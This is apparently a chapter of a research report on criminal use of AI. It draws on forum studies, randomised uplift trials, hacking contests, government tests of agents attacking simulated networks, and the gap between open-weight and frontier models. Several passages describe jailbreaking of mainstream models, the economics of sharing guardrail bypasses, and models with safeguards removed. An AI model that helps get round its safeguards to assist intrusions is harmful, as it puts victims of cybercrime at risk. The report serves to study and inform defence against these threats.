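When the people behind one much-reported chatbot withdrew it, they admitted that it was just a chatbot without restrictions, built on an open model that anyone could use, and that ChatGPT could give the same answers or better ones. The original WormGPT had already closed, in August 2023 according to the security company Rapid7, but copycats kept using the name. CSO Online (2026) reports that several operators now sell under it, and that some take the money and deliver nothing.

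Other researchers also found many short-lived brands. In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) analysed 163 threads from 21 forums, dated January to July 2025. Fifty of the threads discussed a total of 27 criminal AI products. WormGPT came up in 13 threads, while 21 of the products came up only once or twice. The security company Sophos had described ten such products in November 2023. Its *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* reported only three new ones in the following year. The download link for one didn't work, and a forum user dismissed another as no different from ordinary ChatGPT.

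Dupont and colleagues argue that so many of these products were useless or fraudulent that they put people off criminal AI in general. A seller with a working chatbot would now have trouble convincing buyers. This distrust would slow the spread of a paid service much more than that of a free tool, which people can test themselves. For example, new operators were using Mirai's free source code only about two weeks after its release.

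A simpler reason for the poor quality, according to the security company ReliaQuest, is that good AI attack tools are expensive and difficult to build, and still unreliable once built. Criminals therefore trade mostly in access to models that others have made.

### How guardrails raise the cost

Forum users talk more about mainstream AI than about the criminal brands. Dupont and colleagues found 61 threads that mentioned legal AI products. ChatGPT came up in 32 of them, the Chinese model DeepSeek in 17, and Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, in 12. Much of this talk is about jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests that its guardrails should block.

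Jailbreaking was fairly easy at first. From late 2024, users in CrimeBB became frustrated because new methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week or even a few days. In 2026 people were still sharing methods, but these had become more elaborate. Some users had moved to open-weight models on their own computers, where a method keeps working because nobody updates the model. They found those models slower and less capable, and the hardware was expensive. These drawbacks will shrink as open models improve.

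Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails are useful even though determined people get past them. A criminal business needs a method that works every day, and it is hard to build anything large on one that repeatedly fails. The evidence is indirect because it consists mainly of complaints, and anyone with a reliable method has good reason not to publish it. But it is consistent with the refusals that volunteers met in the randomised trial described in the next section.

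The time spent per user also depends on how many people share a working method. Suppose that finding one takes ten hours a week and using it saves each user five hours of other work. Someone working alone would lose five hours a week, but a seller with 100 customers would spend only six minutes a week on each. Crime-as-a-service could therefore undo much of the protection, although all the customers would lose access at once whenever the method failed.

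In 2023 a forum seller charged $1 for a fake nude picture of a real woman, with discounts for large orders. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a service can find customers only if most people can't easily make the pictures themselves, so changes in its price could show whether guardrails are getting stronger or weaker. After Grok made similar pictures available to anyone in early 2026, people had much less reason to pay for them.

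Guardrails do little to stop requests that look innocent. A criminal may want a translation, a script that sorts emails or a web page for a fake shop, and a model has no obvious reason to refuse. Most of the help that skilled users described was of this kind.

Fear of exposure also makes AI less appealing to criminals. In the threads that Dupont and colleagues read, experienced users warned each other that AI companies keep users' conversations and cooperate with the police. Some also distrusted criminal AI services, because the operator could be collecting evidence or taking the customer's stolen data.

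### Programming before and after January 2026

Until the end of 2025, forum users who could already program used AI mainly to save time. They used it instead of searching for error messages and copying from reference sheets. One user had spent an hour trying ten different scripts for downloading emails before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Many of the success stories came from lawful jobs and hobbies.

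Beginners got much less out of AI because they didn't know what to ask for and couldn't find the mistakes in the answers. They also had a good alternative in the many ready-made attack programs available on forums for little or no money. When one user posted instructions for disguising malware with DeepSeek's help, a more experienced member replied that if this was the next generation of malware, defenders would need to work only an hour a day. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw or significantly improve malware.

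In January 2026 forum users began adopting Claude for programming on a large scale. The threads the researchers read for this period over-represent programming, but their separate count of threads mentioning Claude also rose steeply in early 2026. Criminals took at least 17 years to adopt ransomware, but they took up Claude at about the same time as legitimate programmers because it needed no adaptation for ordinary programming.

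There was no sign that this made them rich. Users would announce a program they had finished with AI and later complain that they couldn't make money from it. Prices for software work fell and freelance jobs became scarce. In one typical thread about personal finances, people mentioned doing low-paid manual work alongside fraud. Hughes and colleagues describe AI-assisted programming as a new shared baseline, which gave nobody much of an advantage.

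Use of AI rose quickly in this case, but programmers' income, as far as the forums show, did not. Competition would lead us to expect this, because buyers won't pay much for a program that any seller can write in a day. Programmers' income is then a poor guide to AI's effect on crime, since the savings go to whoever uses the software. Those users will steal more only if access to software had limited them, and the researchers think it rarely did.

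From mid-2025, forum users grew more worried about losing legal programming jobs to AI. Hughes and colleagues suggest that layoffs might push skilled people into fraud and other cybercrime, and that this may become AI's most important effect on cybercrime. A recession in the software industry could add many such people within a year or two, even if AI didn't make any of them better at crime.

### Spam, bots and romance scams

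AI helped most in businesses that were already automated and earned very little per item. One example is filling websites with text, getting them ranked high on Google and earning money from ads. From 2024 these site owners complained of falling income, because many readers now ask a chatbot instead of searching, and Google puts its own AI summary above the results. They responded by using AI to produce far more pages. If income per page falls by four fifths, an owner needs five times as many pages to earn the same, so the volume of spam can jump without any rise in profit.

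These schemes still took a lot of manual work. Users who made e-books with ChatGPT copied the text into a document, corrected it and made it sound more human, and often earned no more than a few hundred dollars a week. Others tried to influence chatbots by planting mentions of a brand on sites that AI companies use as sources.

AI helped operators of social media bots avoid detection, because platforms find bots by looking for repeated patterns. A language model can vary the wording of every message, and operators had long known how to vary the timing. The University of Edinburgh, where one of the researchers works, says that hiding such patterns was among the most successful uses of AI in the study, along with running bots for fraud and for the harassment of women.

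People who run romance scams, or sell sexual chats under a false identity, used AI to talk to more customers at once. Some instead used it to give a few customers better attention. One user described answering messages in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, making a live video call with a false face. But sellers also reported that there were fewer victims because lonely people were turning to chatbots for company, and that the remaining victims had become more suspicious. A few sellers now advertised a real woman and charged more for her.

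Benoît Dupont gives another reason to expect AI to help fraud before it helps malware. In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, he points out that organisations often have AI systems protecting them, while individuals have little such protection.

Even within fraud, talk about AI is concentrated at the early stages. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched nine fraud communities on Dread, a forum reached through the anonymity network Tor, for 32 expressions for AI models, tools and companies. The data run from February 2018 to January 2026.

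| Subject of the community | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen cards and data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| False identity documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Exploiting banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering money | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The last two communities had only eight mentions of AI. They are small, but at the rate of the other communities outside hacking, they would have had about 25. The first mention about banks came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first about laundering came after 27 months. This fits the view that AI has done little to help criminals turn stolen money into money they can spend. But this is only a count of words, and someone who uses a chatbot to write to a bank may never mention it.

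### A surge of advertisements in early 2026

AI was a minor subject on the forums that Sophos reviewed in 2024. One large Russian-language forum had fewer than 150 posts about language models in a year, compared with more than 1,000 about cryptocurrency. Sophos noticed only a small shift towards using AI for spam and for searching large amounts of data.

Activity increased in 2026. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes resold access to ChatGPT and Claude, and an increase since January in offers to hire or team up with AI specialists. Leak Bazaar, the marketplace for stolen company files, advertised machine learning that separates useful material from worthless material. This would be an important product if it worked, because sorting old files is a step where AI might suddenly change extortion. But Sophos didn't check the sellers' claims, and some of the other products look like old tools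 with an AI label. One seller offered a version of Cobalt Strike, a well-known program for controlling computers after a break-in, with a connection to Claude.

Muncaster (2026) reports in *Infosecurity Europe* that Halcyon, a company that sells protection against ransomware, examined 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five underground markets. Halcyon found that posts about AI tools rose from 38 in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026, or about 39-fold.

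The four kinds of tools were chatbots without guardrails, fake voices and faces for identity fraud, malware and other attack systems that use AI, and jailbroken or stolen access to ordinary AI services. One attack system was an automated call centre that supposedly spoke 25 languages and added background office noise. But stolen and jailbroken access made up most of the market, and a stolen ChatGPT account cost as little as ten cents.

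We can't convert this rise into years of growth, because two monthly figures don't give an earlier growth rate. December may also have been unusually quiet. Many sellers use automated shops on Telegram, and one seller with a bot can post the same offer hundreds of times. Halcyon counted posts, and that count may have little to do with how many people bought the tools or used them successfully. Prices near zero suggest plentiful supply more than strong demand.

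The advertisements multiplied just as forum users were adopting Claude, and Sophos noticed more demand for specialists in the same months. Three sources with different methods therefore point to a real increase in interest at the start of 2026, though only Halcyon's count suggests that it was close to 39-fold.

### What can we infer from silence?

Hughes and colleagues concede that people may have found good uses for AI without mentioning them, but doubt that this has happened on a large scale. When an earlier tool worked, other people soon sold copies, wrote guides or charged for help, as they did with Zeus. If AI had transformed hacking, we would expect a similar secondary market, but they found hardly any sign of one in the forum data.

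The strength of this evidence depends on how likely we would be to see criminals' success with AI on open forums. Suppose that before looking at any forum, we thought there was a 50% chance that AI had already transformed hacking for many criminals. If we would see signs of such a change 90% of the time, finding none lowers the probability to about 9%. If we would see them only half the time, the probability falls to about 33%.

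A sudden jump would probably show up on crime forums, because sellers want customers and a proven AI tool would make its maker famous. Forums already contain plenty of evidence of AI use in spam and romance scams, so users don't keep every success to themselves. Halcyon's Cynthia Kaiser told Computer Weekly that sellers test new tools on the dark web before distributing them through Telegram. If so, forums should give some early warning.

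CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join, but the most capable groups work in private. Dupont and colleagues partly fill this gap by including forums that vet new members or admit them only by invitation. They found much the same mixture of experiments, doubts and poor products, and judged that criminals were still in a stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025. Leaked chats from the ransomware gang Black Basta, which mention ChatGPT for emails and code, are consistent with these findings. But members of closed forums also compete with each other, and Dupont and colleagues warn that these members may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves. Some posters are undercover analysts.

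With earlier technologies, useful criminal tools led to forum discussion and visible markets, but this pattern may be less reliable for AI. Zeus was hard to set up, which created a market for help. Someone with a good AI model can ask the model instead, so the question never appears on a forum. The security company Flashpoint reports that individual criminals increasingly run AI tools on their own computers and have less need of public forums, while sales of criminal AI services take place mostly on Telegram.

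The number of threads on a subject is also hard to interpret, because a decline could mean that AI worked well or that it didn't. Discussion of writing articles with AI peaked early and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that the methods had begun to work so well that people no longer needed to discuss them. Discussion of Dark AI also declined, and talk of jailbreaking mainstream models largely replaced it. Many users had described the Dark AI products as not very useful. What people wrote helps to distinguish the two explanations, but that evidence is missing when people stop posting about a subject.

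Forum posts are also better evidence of how many people use a technology than of how much damage the most capable users do. Ten operators with an excellent tool could cause large losses without changing the tone of 175,000 threads. The researchers' advice to governments and companies, "don't panic", is therefore better supported for the many small-time criminals than for the most capable few.

It also applies only to the period the researchers studied. The last threads they examined date from 10 July 2026, before the rise in AI-driven attacks that the NCSC reported for the autumn. A packaged tool such as ARTEX is closer to the gang in a box than anything they found on the forums.

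## A randomised trial of AI help for less skilled attackers

A randomised trial can show what beginners would have managed without AI, which forum posts can't. Chance alone decides who gets the AI, so any large difference between the groups probably comes from the AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call such experiments human uplift studies and report that these studies increasingly influence decisions about releasing and governing models.

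The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned a randomised trial on hacking from RAND, an American research institute, to find out how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. Some were novices, and others were technical people, including some with a background in cybersecurity.

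All participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that made up a complete attack on a practice target. The challenges covered computer networks, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Only half of the participants, chosen at random, could use AI chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best available when the trial began.

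### Small gains on the easiest chain

The share of novices who finished the easiest chain was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it, and the share of technical participants was 5 points higher. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimates were statistically insignificant, meaning differences of that size could easily arise by chance even if AI had no effect.

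Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These figures were also not statistically significant, and they compare only the people who finished, who were not a random subset of each group. If AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, they lowered the AI group's average speed, and the true speed-up for an individual novice could be more than 2.2 times.

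Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those people (about one in five of everyone with AI) had to try at least three more times. The refusals are consistent with complaints on crime forums about guardrails, but we can't estimate from the trial how many more people would have finished without them, because RAND didn't include a third group using the same models with the guardrails removed.

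### How large could the real effect be?

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with a result. For a difference between two groups of *n* people each, in which shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ finish, it extends in both directions by roughly

margin = 1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

If half of the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. If 30% finished without AI and 48% finished with it, the difference would be 18 points with a margin of error of 21 points, so AI's true effect on the completion rate could be anything from a 3-point decrease to a 39-point increase. The table shows how this interval changes with the number of novices and the share who finish without AI.

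| Novices in each group | Finish without AI | Finish with AI | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 30% | 48% | −3 to +39 points |
| 39 | 5% | 23% | +3 to +33 points |
| 26 | 30% | 48% | −8 to +44 points |
| 26 | 5% | 23% | 0 to +36 points |

These intervals are illustrations, not RAND's estimates, and the formula is rough when few people finish. But every interval is at least 30 points wide.

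An insignificant result therefore doesn't prove that AI is useless to novices. In the first row, a true gain of 36 points would fit the data as well as no gain, since both are 18 points from the observed result. The result doesn't prove that AI helps either, and AI could even do harm, for example by giving confident but wrong advice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word implies an improvement. The trial is evidence against a very large effect, however. If the chatbots of 2025 had turned most novices into competent attackers, even 26 people per group would probably have been enough to detect it.

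A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Under the assumptions in the first row, a true gain of 18 points would produce a significant result only about 38% of the time. Raising that to the usual target of 80% would take about 111 novices in each group. For a gain of 5 points, like the one among technical participants, each group would need nearly 1,400 people.

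The comparison between novices and technical people is even less certain, because it combines the uncertainty of both estimates. AI's estimated benefit was 18 points for novices and 5 for technical people. That difference of 13 points has a margin of error of about 30 points if each tier had 39 people per group. RAND sees a hint of "skill-levelling", in which AI helps the least skilled most, and rightly calls the evidence limited.

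The same 18-point gain could also be a modest step or a large jump, depending on the share of novices who succeed without AI. Going from 30% to 48% multiplies the number of successful novices by 1.6, while going from 5% to 23% multiplies it by 4.6. If every novice took up AI at once, the first increase would equal about two and a half years of growth in a crime that grows 20% a year, and the second would equal more than eight.

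The trial had a different problem on the harder chains. Almost everybody failed them, so the results couldn't show partial help. Someone who would have stopped at the second question without AI, but reached the second-last with it, would still count as a failure. The trial could also easily have missed rare successes. Even if none of the 78 or so people with AI had finished a hard chain, the true success rate could have been as high as about 4%, or 400 out of 10,000 would-be attackers.

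### Help with getting started

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. RAND distinguishes this "onboarding" uplift from "execution" uplift, which would improve every step. With AI, people picked up some basic skills, enough motivation to carry on, or both. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) found something similar when a student with no experience of breaking into systems used an AI agent, but one student is very little evidence.

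The two kinds of uplift affect long attacks differently. If an attack has five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of passing each, about 3% of attempts succeed. Raising only the first step to 75% increases successes by half, and even certain success at that step would only double them. Raising all five to 75% makes successes 7.6 times as common. Onboarding uplift alone therefore has a limited effect, unless it leads many people to try who otherwise never would have.

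Those extra people could matter. In the calculation by Murray and colleagues, onboarding would mainly raise the number of attackers. The trial doesn't measure that increase, because everyone in it had already agreed to take part. A beginner who wants to rob a company also has options that a control group lacks, such as buying access to the company's network from a broker. AI probably improves less on what criminals can already buy than on what they could do alone.

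### Other trials and hacking contests

Human trials were scarce when RAND began. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven leading AI developers with running such a trial, and that trial was about biological weapons. Two other experiments have since found clearer effects on hacking.

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues gave a set of eight hacking tasks to 38 novices, who made 101 attempts in total. Some attempts used code written by mid-2025 models, and others used only the internet. People with the AI's code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). Counting steps makes a small trial more sensitive than counting finished attacks, because it includes partial progress. But when the researchers analysed the eight tasks separately and combined the results, the effect was no longer significant.

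The trial also showed signs of skill-levelling. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the AI's code, the weaker performers closed 47% of the gap to the best ones when they had it. Some of that could be chance, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time anyway.

The largest effect comes from a trial in China that tested an AI agent instead of a chatbot. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by their experience of penetration testing, which is breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer. The researchers connected it to a DeepSeek model that seldom refused such work. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network resembling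 a company's.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average number of security weaknesses demonstrated | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 66 | 27 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |
| Attacked something outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

By the formula above, the 50-point difference in reaching the internal network has an interval of roughly 24 to 76 points. Each group had only 20 people, fewer than any group size assumed for RAND's novices, but the effect was large enough to detect. The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. AI didn't replace talent, though, since the best individual score came from someone working without it.

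Several differences could explain why this result is so much stronger than RAND's. The AI could act on its own, the model was newer and rarely refused, and the participants were capable enough that all 40 gained a first foothold in the network. We can't tell which difference mattered most, because the two studies differ in all of these ways at once.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 players who used an AI assistant in a 24-hour university hacking contest. The contest had no control group, so it doesn't measure uplift, but the players' vague instructions often held them back more than the model's reasoning did. Agents that wrote their own instructions avoided this problem, and the best of them would have come second overall, for about $96 in fees. If novices in RAND's trial had the same difficulty, a chatbot's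 answers would have helped them much less than the same model working as an agent.

Contests where teams choose whether to use AI are harder to interpret. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human teams in a contest the company ran in November 2025. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high as the human teams' across all active participants, but only 1.7 times as high among teams that had solved at least one challenge. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from human teams that solved nothing, some of which may hardly have tried.

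Experienced teams gained most from AI in that contest, and less skilled ones did worse with it, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). This is the opposite of skill-levelling, but the teams using AI may have differed from the others in many ways. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in another of the company's contests used agents. Strong teams seem to adopt agents first, so comparing teams with and without AI overstates its benefit unless AI is assigned at random.

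### When the agent does the work

RAND's own researchers soon made the trial's findings outdated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), published four weeks after the trial, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the full set cost less than $20. The researchers used plain instructions that required no knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a program got stuck. Most people in the trial had failed the harder chains after up to eight hours with a chatbot.

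The main reason not to use the trial as a forecast is that it measured people who asked a chatbot for advice and then had to carry it out themselves. With an agent, a user's lack of skill matters much less, so the uplift for a novice approaches the full difference between what the agent can do and what the novice can do alone. On the harder chains, that difference grew from almost nothing with the models of August 2025 to almost the maximum possible with those of April 2026.

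Steady improvement can produce such a leap. If an attack has ten steps and an AI system gets each right 60% of the time, it completes the whole attack in 0.6% of attempts. At 95% per step, it completes 60%, a hundred times as many. A trial that counts only finished attacks will show almost no uplift for years and then a great deal within months, even if the models were improving steadily at individual steps.

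However, the retest was not a human trial. The researchers chose and ran the tool, whereas a real novice would have to install it and get past any refusals. One model also saved time and money by building on progress another had left on the target. Nobody was defending the practice systems. Sperisen and colleagues argue that such tests are becoming too easy to be informative. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models had beaten the UK institute's hardest simulated network by December 2026.

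People still improve the results when the agent is weaker or the target is harder. Yu and colleagues also let their DeepSeek agent attack the network alone. It found 22 weaknesses, more than the average person with AI, but it never reached the internal network, while 13 of the 20 people using it got that far. This was a single run, and another might have gone better. On two smaller tasks, which involved working out what a program does without its source code, the best agents needed no human help. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) found that three models, including the open-weight Kimi K3, did about as well as the top performers in an earlier study of 48 people.

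Trials of AI help with laboratory biology have become outdated in the same way. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the conversations from a 2025 trial and found that the models had often given novices wrong advice, while 2026 models gave more accurate answers. The researchers could tell from the conversations, but not from a completion rate, which part of the failure newer models might remove.

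RAND recommends that future measurements focus on bottleneck tasks, where a little help from AI could quickly lead to more successful attacks. None of these trials covered the steps that seem to limit ransomware gangs, such as negotiating with victims.

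## Claude Mythos Preview and the delay before criminals get equal models

RAND's researchers ran their retest with an agent that anyone could buy. The strongest hacking models of 2026 have been harder to get, because developers have limited who can buy them or added safeguards. The access delay is how long criminals must wait for an equally capable model they can use freely, usually an open-weight one.

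### Project Glasswing and the size of the jump

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview and a programme called Project Glasswing. The company thought the model was too good at hacking for general release, so it let about 50 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, use it to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 2 June that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that about 150 more organisations would join.

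The programme relies on partners repairing flaws before criminals get an equal model. Criminals then can't use those flaws against anyone who has installed the updates, but EternalBlue showed that many organisations don't install updates in time.

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen hacking tests into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the same spring, was about three months ahead. Most of these tests measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit.

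The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, heavily checked software for transferring data that its developers had already scanned with other AI tools.

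A lead of seven months is too short to count as a discontinuity, but hacking ability was growing very fast. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. The institute measures length by how long a human expert would need. At that pace, the length grows about 2.8-fold in seven months. If intrusions had been growing by 20% a year, a sudden 2.8-fold rise would equal nearly six years of growth. A jump that is modest for AI could therefore be large for crime, if crime rose in the same proportion.

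### Claude Fable 5, with safeguards

On 9 June, two months after the restricted release, Anthropic began selling a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. According to the website mythos.one, its safeguards send high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Trusted partners can use Mythos 5, a version with some of those safeguards removed.

A criminal who runs into Mythos 5's safeguards may still get some help from Opus 4.8. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, Epoch AI lists a success rate of 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. The safeguards would therefore cut the success rate by more than half, and further if Opus 4.8 also refused.

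A supplier can also switch off a closed model, but not an open-weight one. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that the US government halted Fable and Mythos in June and that the model returned in July with the government involved.

Some sceptics thought the alarm over Mythos Preview was exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 had similar scores and its launch hadn't led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI attributes the similar scores partly to tests that used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly to tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. The lack of a catastrophe is hard to interpret, because safeguards may have worked, criminals may have needed more time, or something other than hacking skill may have limited them.

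### Simulated attacks from April to December

AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One of these networks, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

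| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 1 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
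| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The results for the later version of Mythos Preview come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score close together. Three successes in ten fit a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be luck.

Zero Energy, the hardest range, took AISI five months to build and imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI had planted a weak route into its earlier ranges for the models to find, but its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this one had none. The two OpenAI models still broke into it in every run that finished. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Even 12 successes out of 12 are consistent with a true success rate as low as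 about 78%, but GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had failed every time, so luck can't explain the results.

The newer model was also much cheaper. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour run in the headline was the fastest and cost about $50.

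Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes test conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards. The network had automatic security controls, but nobody was watching it or responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users. But the models had no internet access, and AISI thinks they can probably do more than the test required.

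For profit-driven crime, some of these conditions matter less than others. A criminal with an equally good open-weight model would have no effective safeguards to get past. The extra starting access is also less of an advantage than it seems, because criminals can cheaply buy access to a company's network from brokers. The lack of active defenders is the most serious limitation. A large company's security staff might notice an intrusion that takes 15 hours, but many small companies have nobody watching around the clock, or at all.

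Zero Energy also seems to be beyond a model of Mythos Preview's level. Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview at 29.2% on CyScenarioBench, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. If the scores are comparable, Mythos Preview was about as good as GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy. So criminals who obtain a Mythos-level model will not have what AISI tested in November.

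### How far behind are open-weight models?

The most relevant measurements come from AISI's hacking tests. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The best open model it tested, the Chinese GLM-5.2 from June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks, but only Opus 4.5 from the previous November on whole attacks. Safeguards hardly hindered the tests. One open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again.

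A shrinking gap means open models are improving faster than the best closed ones. Measured from the midpoint of each range, the gap fell from 8 months to 5.5 in roughly a year. Open models therefore made about 14.5 months' worth of closed-model progress in those 12 months, a pace about a fifth faster.

General measures of ability give similar or smaller gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend of one popular index to show the gap disappearing on 3 December 2026, but he doubted this because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On that date, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind.

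A model's hacking ability sometimes lags behind its general ability. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, shortly before Moonshot published its weights on 27 July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and the previous best open model scored 24%, according to Forkast.

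On The Last Ones, the American models averaged 28.5 steps and Kimi K3 averaged 17, close to the 16 of Claude Opus 4.6, which was five to six months older. So on whole attacks, the open models were about as far behind as AISI's general estimate suggests, even though Kimi K3 looked much weaker at writing exploits.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the training data that Moonshot removed

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October. The model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before it released the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). According to the launch post on Moonshot's Kimi blog, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%.

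The removal added only a short delay. Moonshot published the new weights on 4 November, 100 days after Kimi K3's. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points in that time. At an even pace, the 9.5 points that Moonshot gave up equal about 17 days of progress, or perhaps a month if the last points before 100% are harder to gain.

An attacker who isn't in a hurry could also make up for some of the lost ability by retrying. A model that succeeds 81% of the time fails twice as often as one that succeeds 90.5% of the time (19% versus 9.5%). With two independent attempts at each task, the weaker model would fail both less than 4% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that lacks some piece of knowledge will probably fail again, so retrying would help less than this.

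The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of models getting better at programming and working independently. Moonshot's experience fits this view. A developer can leave texts about hacking out of the training data, but leaving out programming as well would ruin the product. People who have the weights can also train the model on the missing texts.

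K3.1 Pro may already write exploits about as well as the best closed models did in the summer. Moonshot reported a score of 33% for Kimi K3 on its exploit test, so close to the model's 32% on ExploitBench that the two tests may be the same or very similar. If they are, K3.1 Pro's 81% is better than the 76.2% that the leading American models averaged in July. But a model that writes exploits well can still get lost in a long attack, so this score doesn't show how K3.1 Pro would do on The Last Ones.

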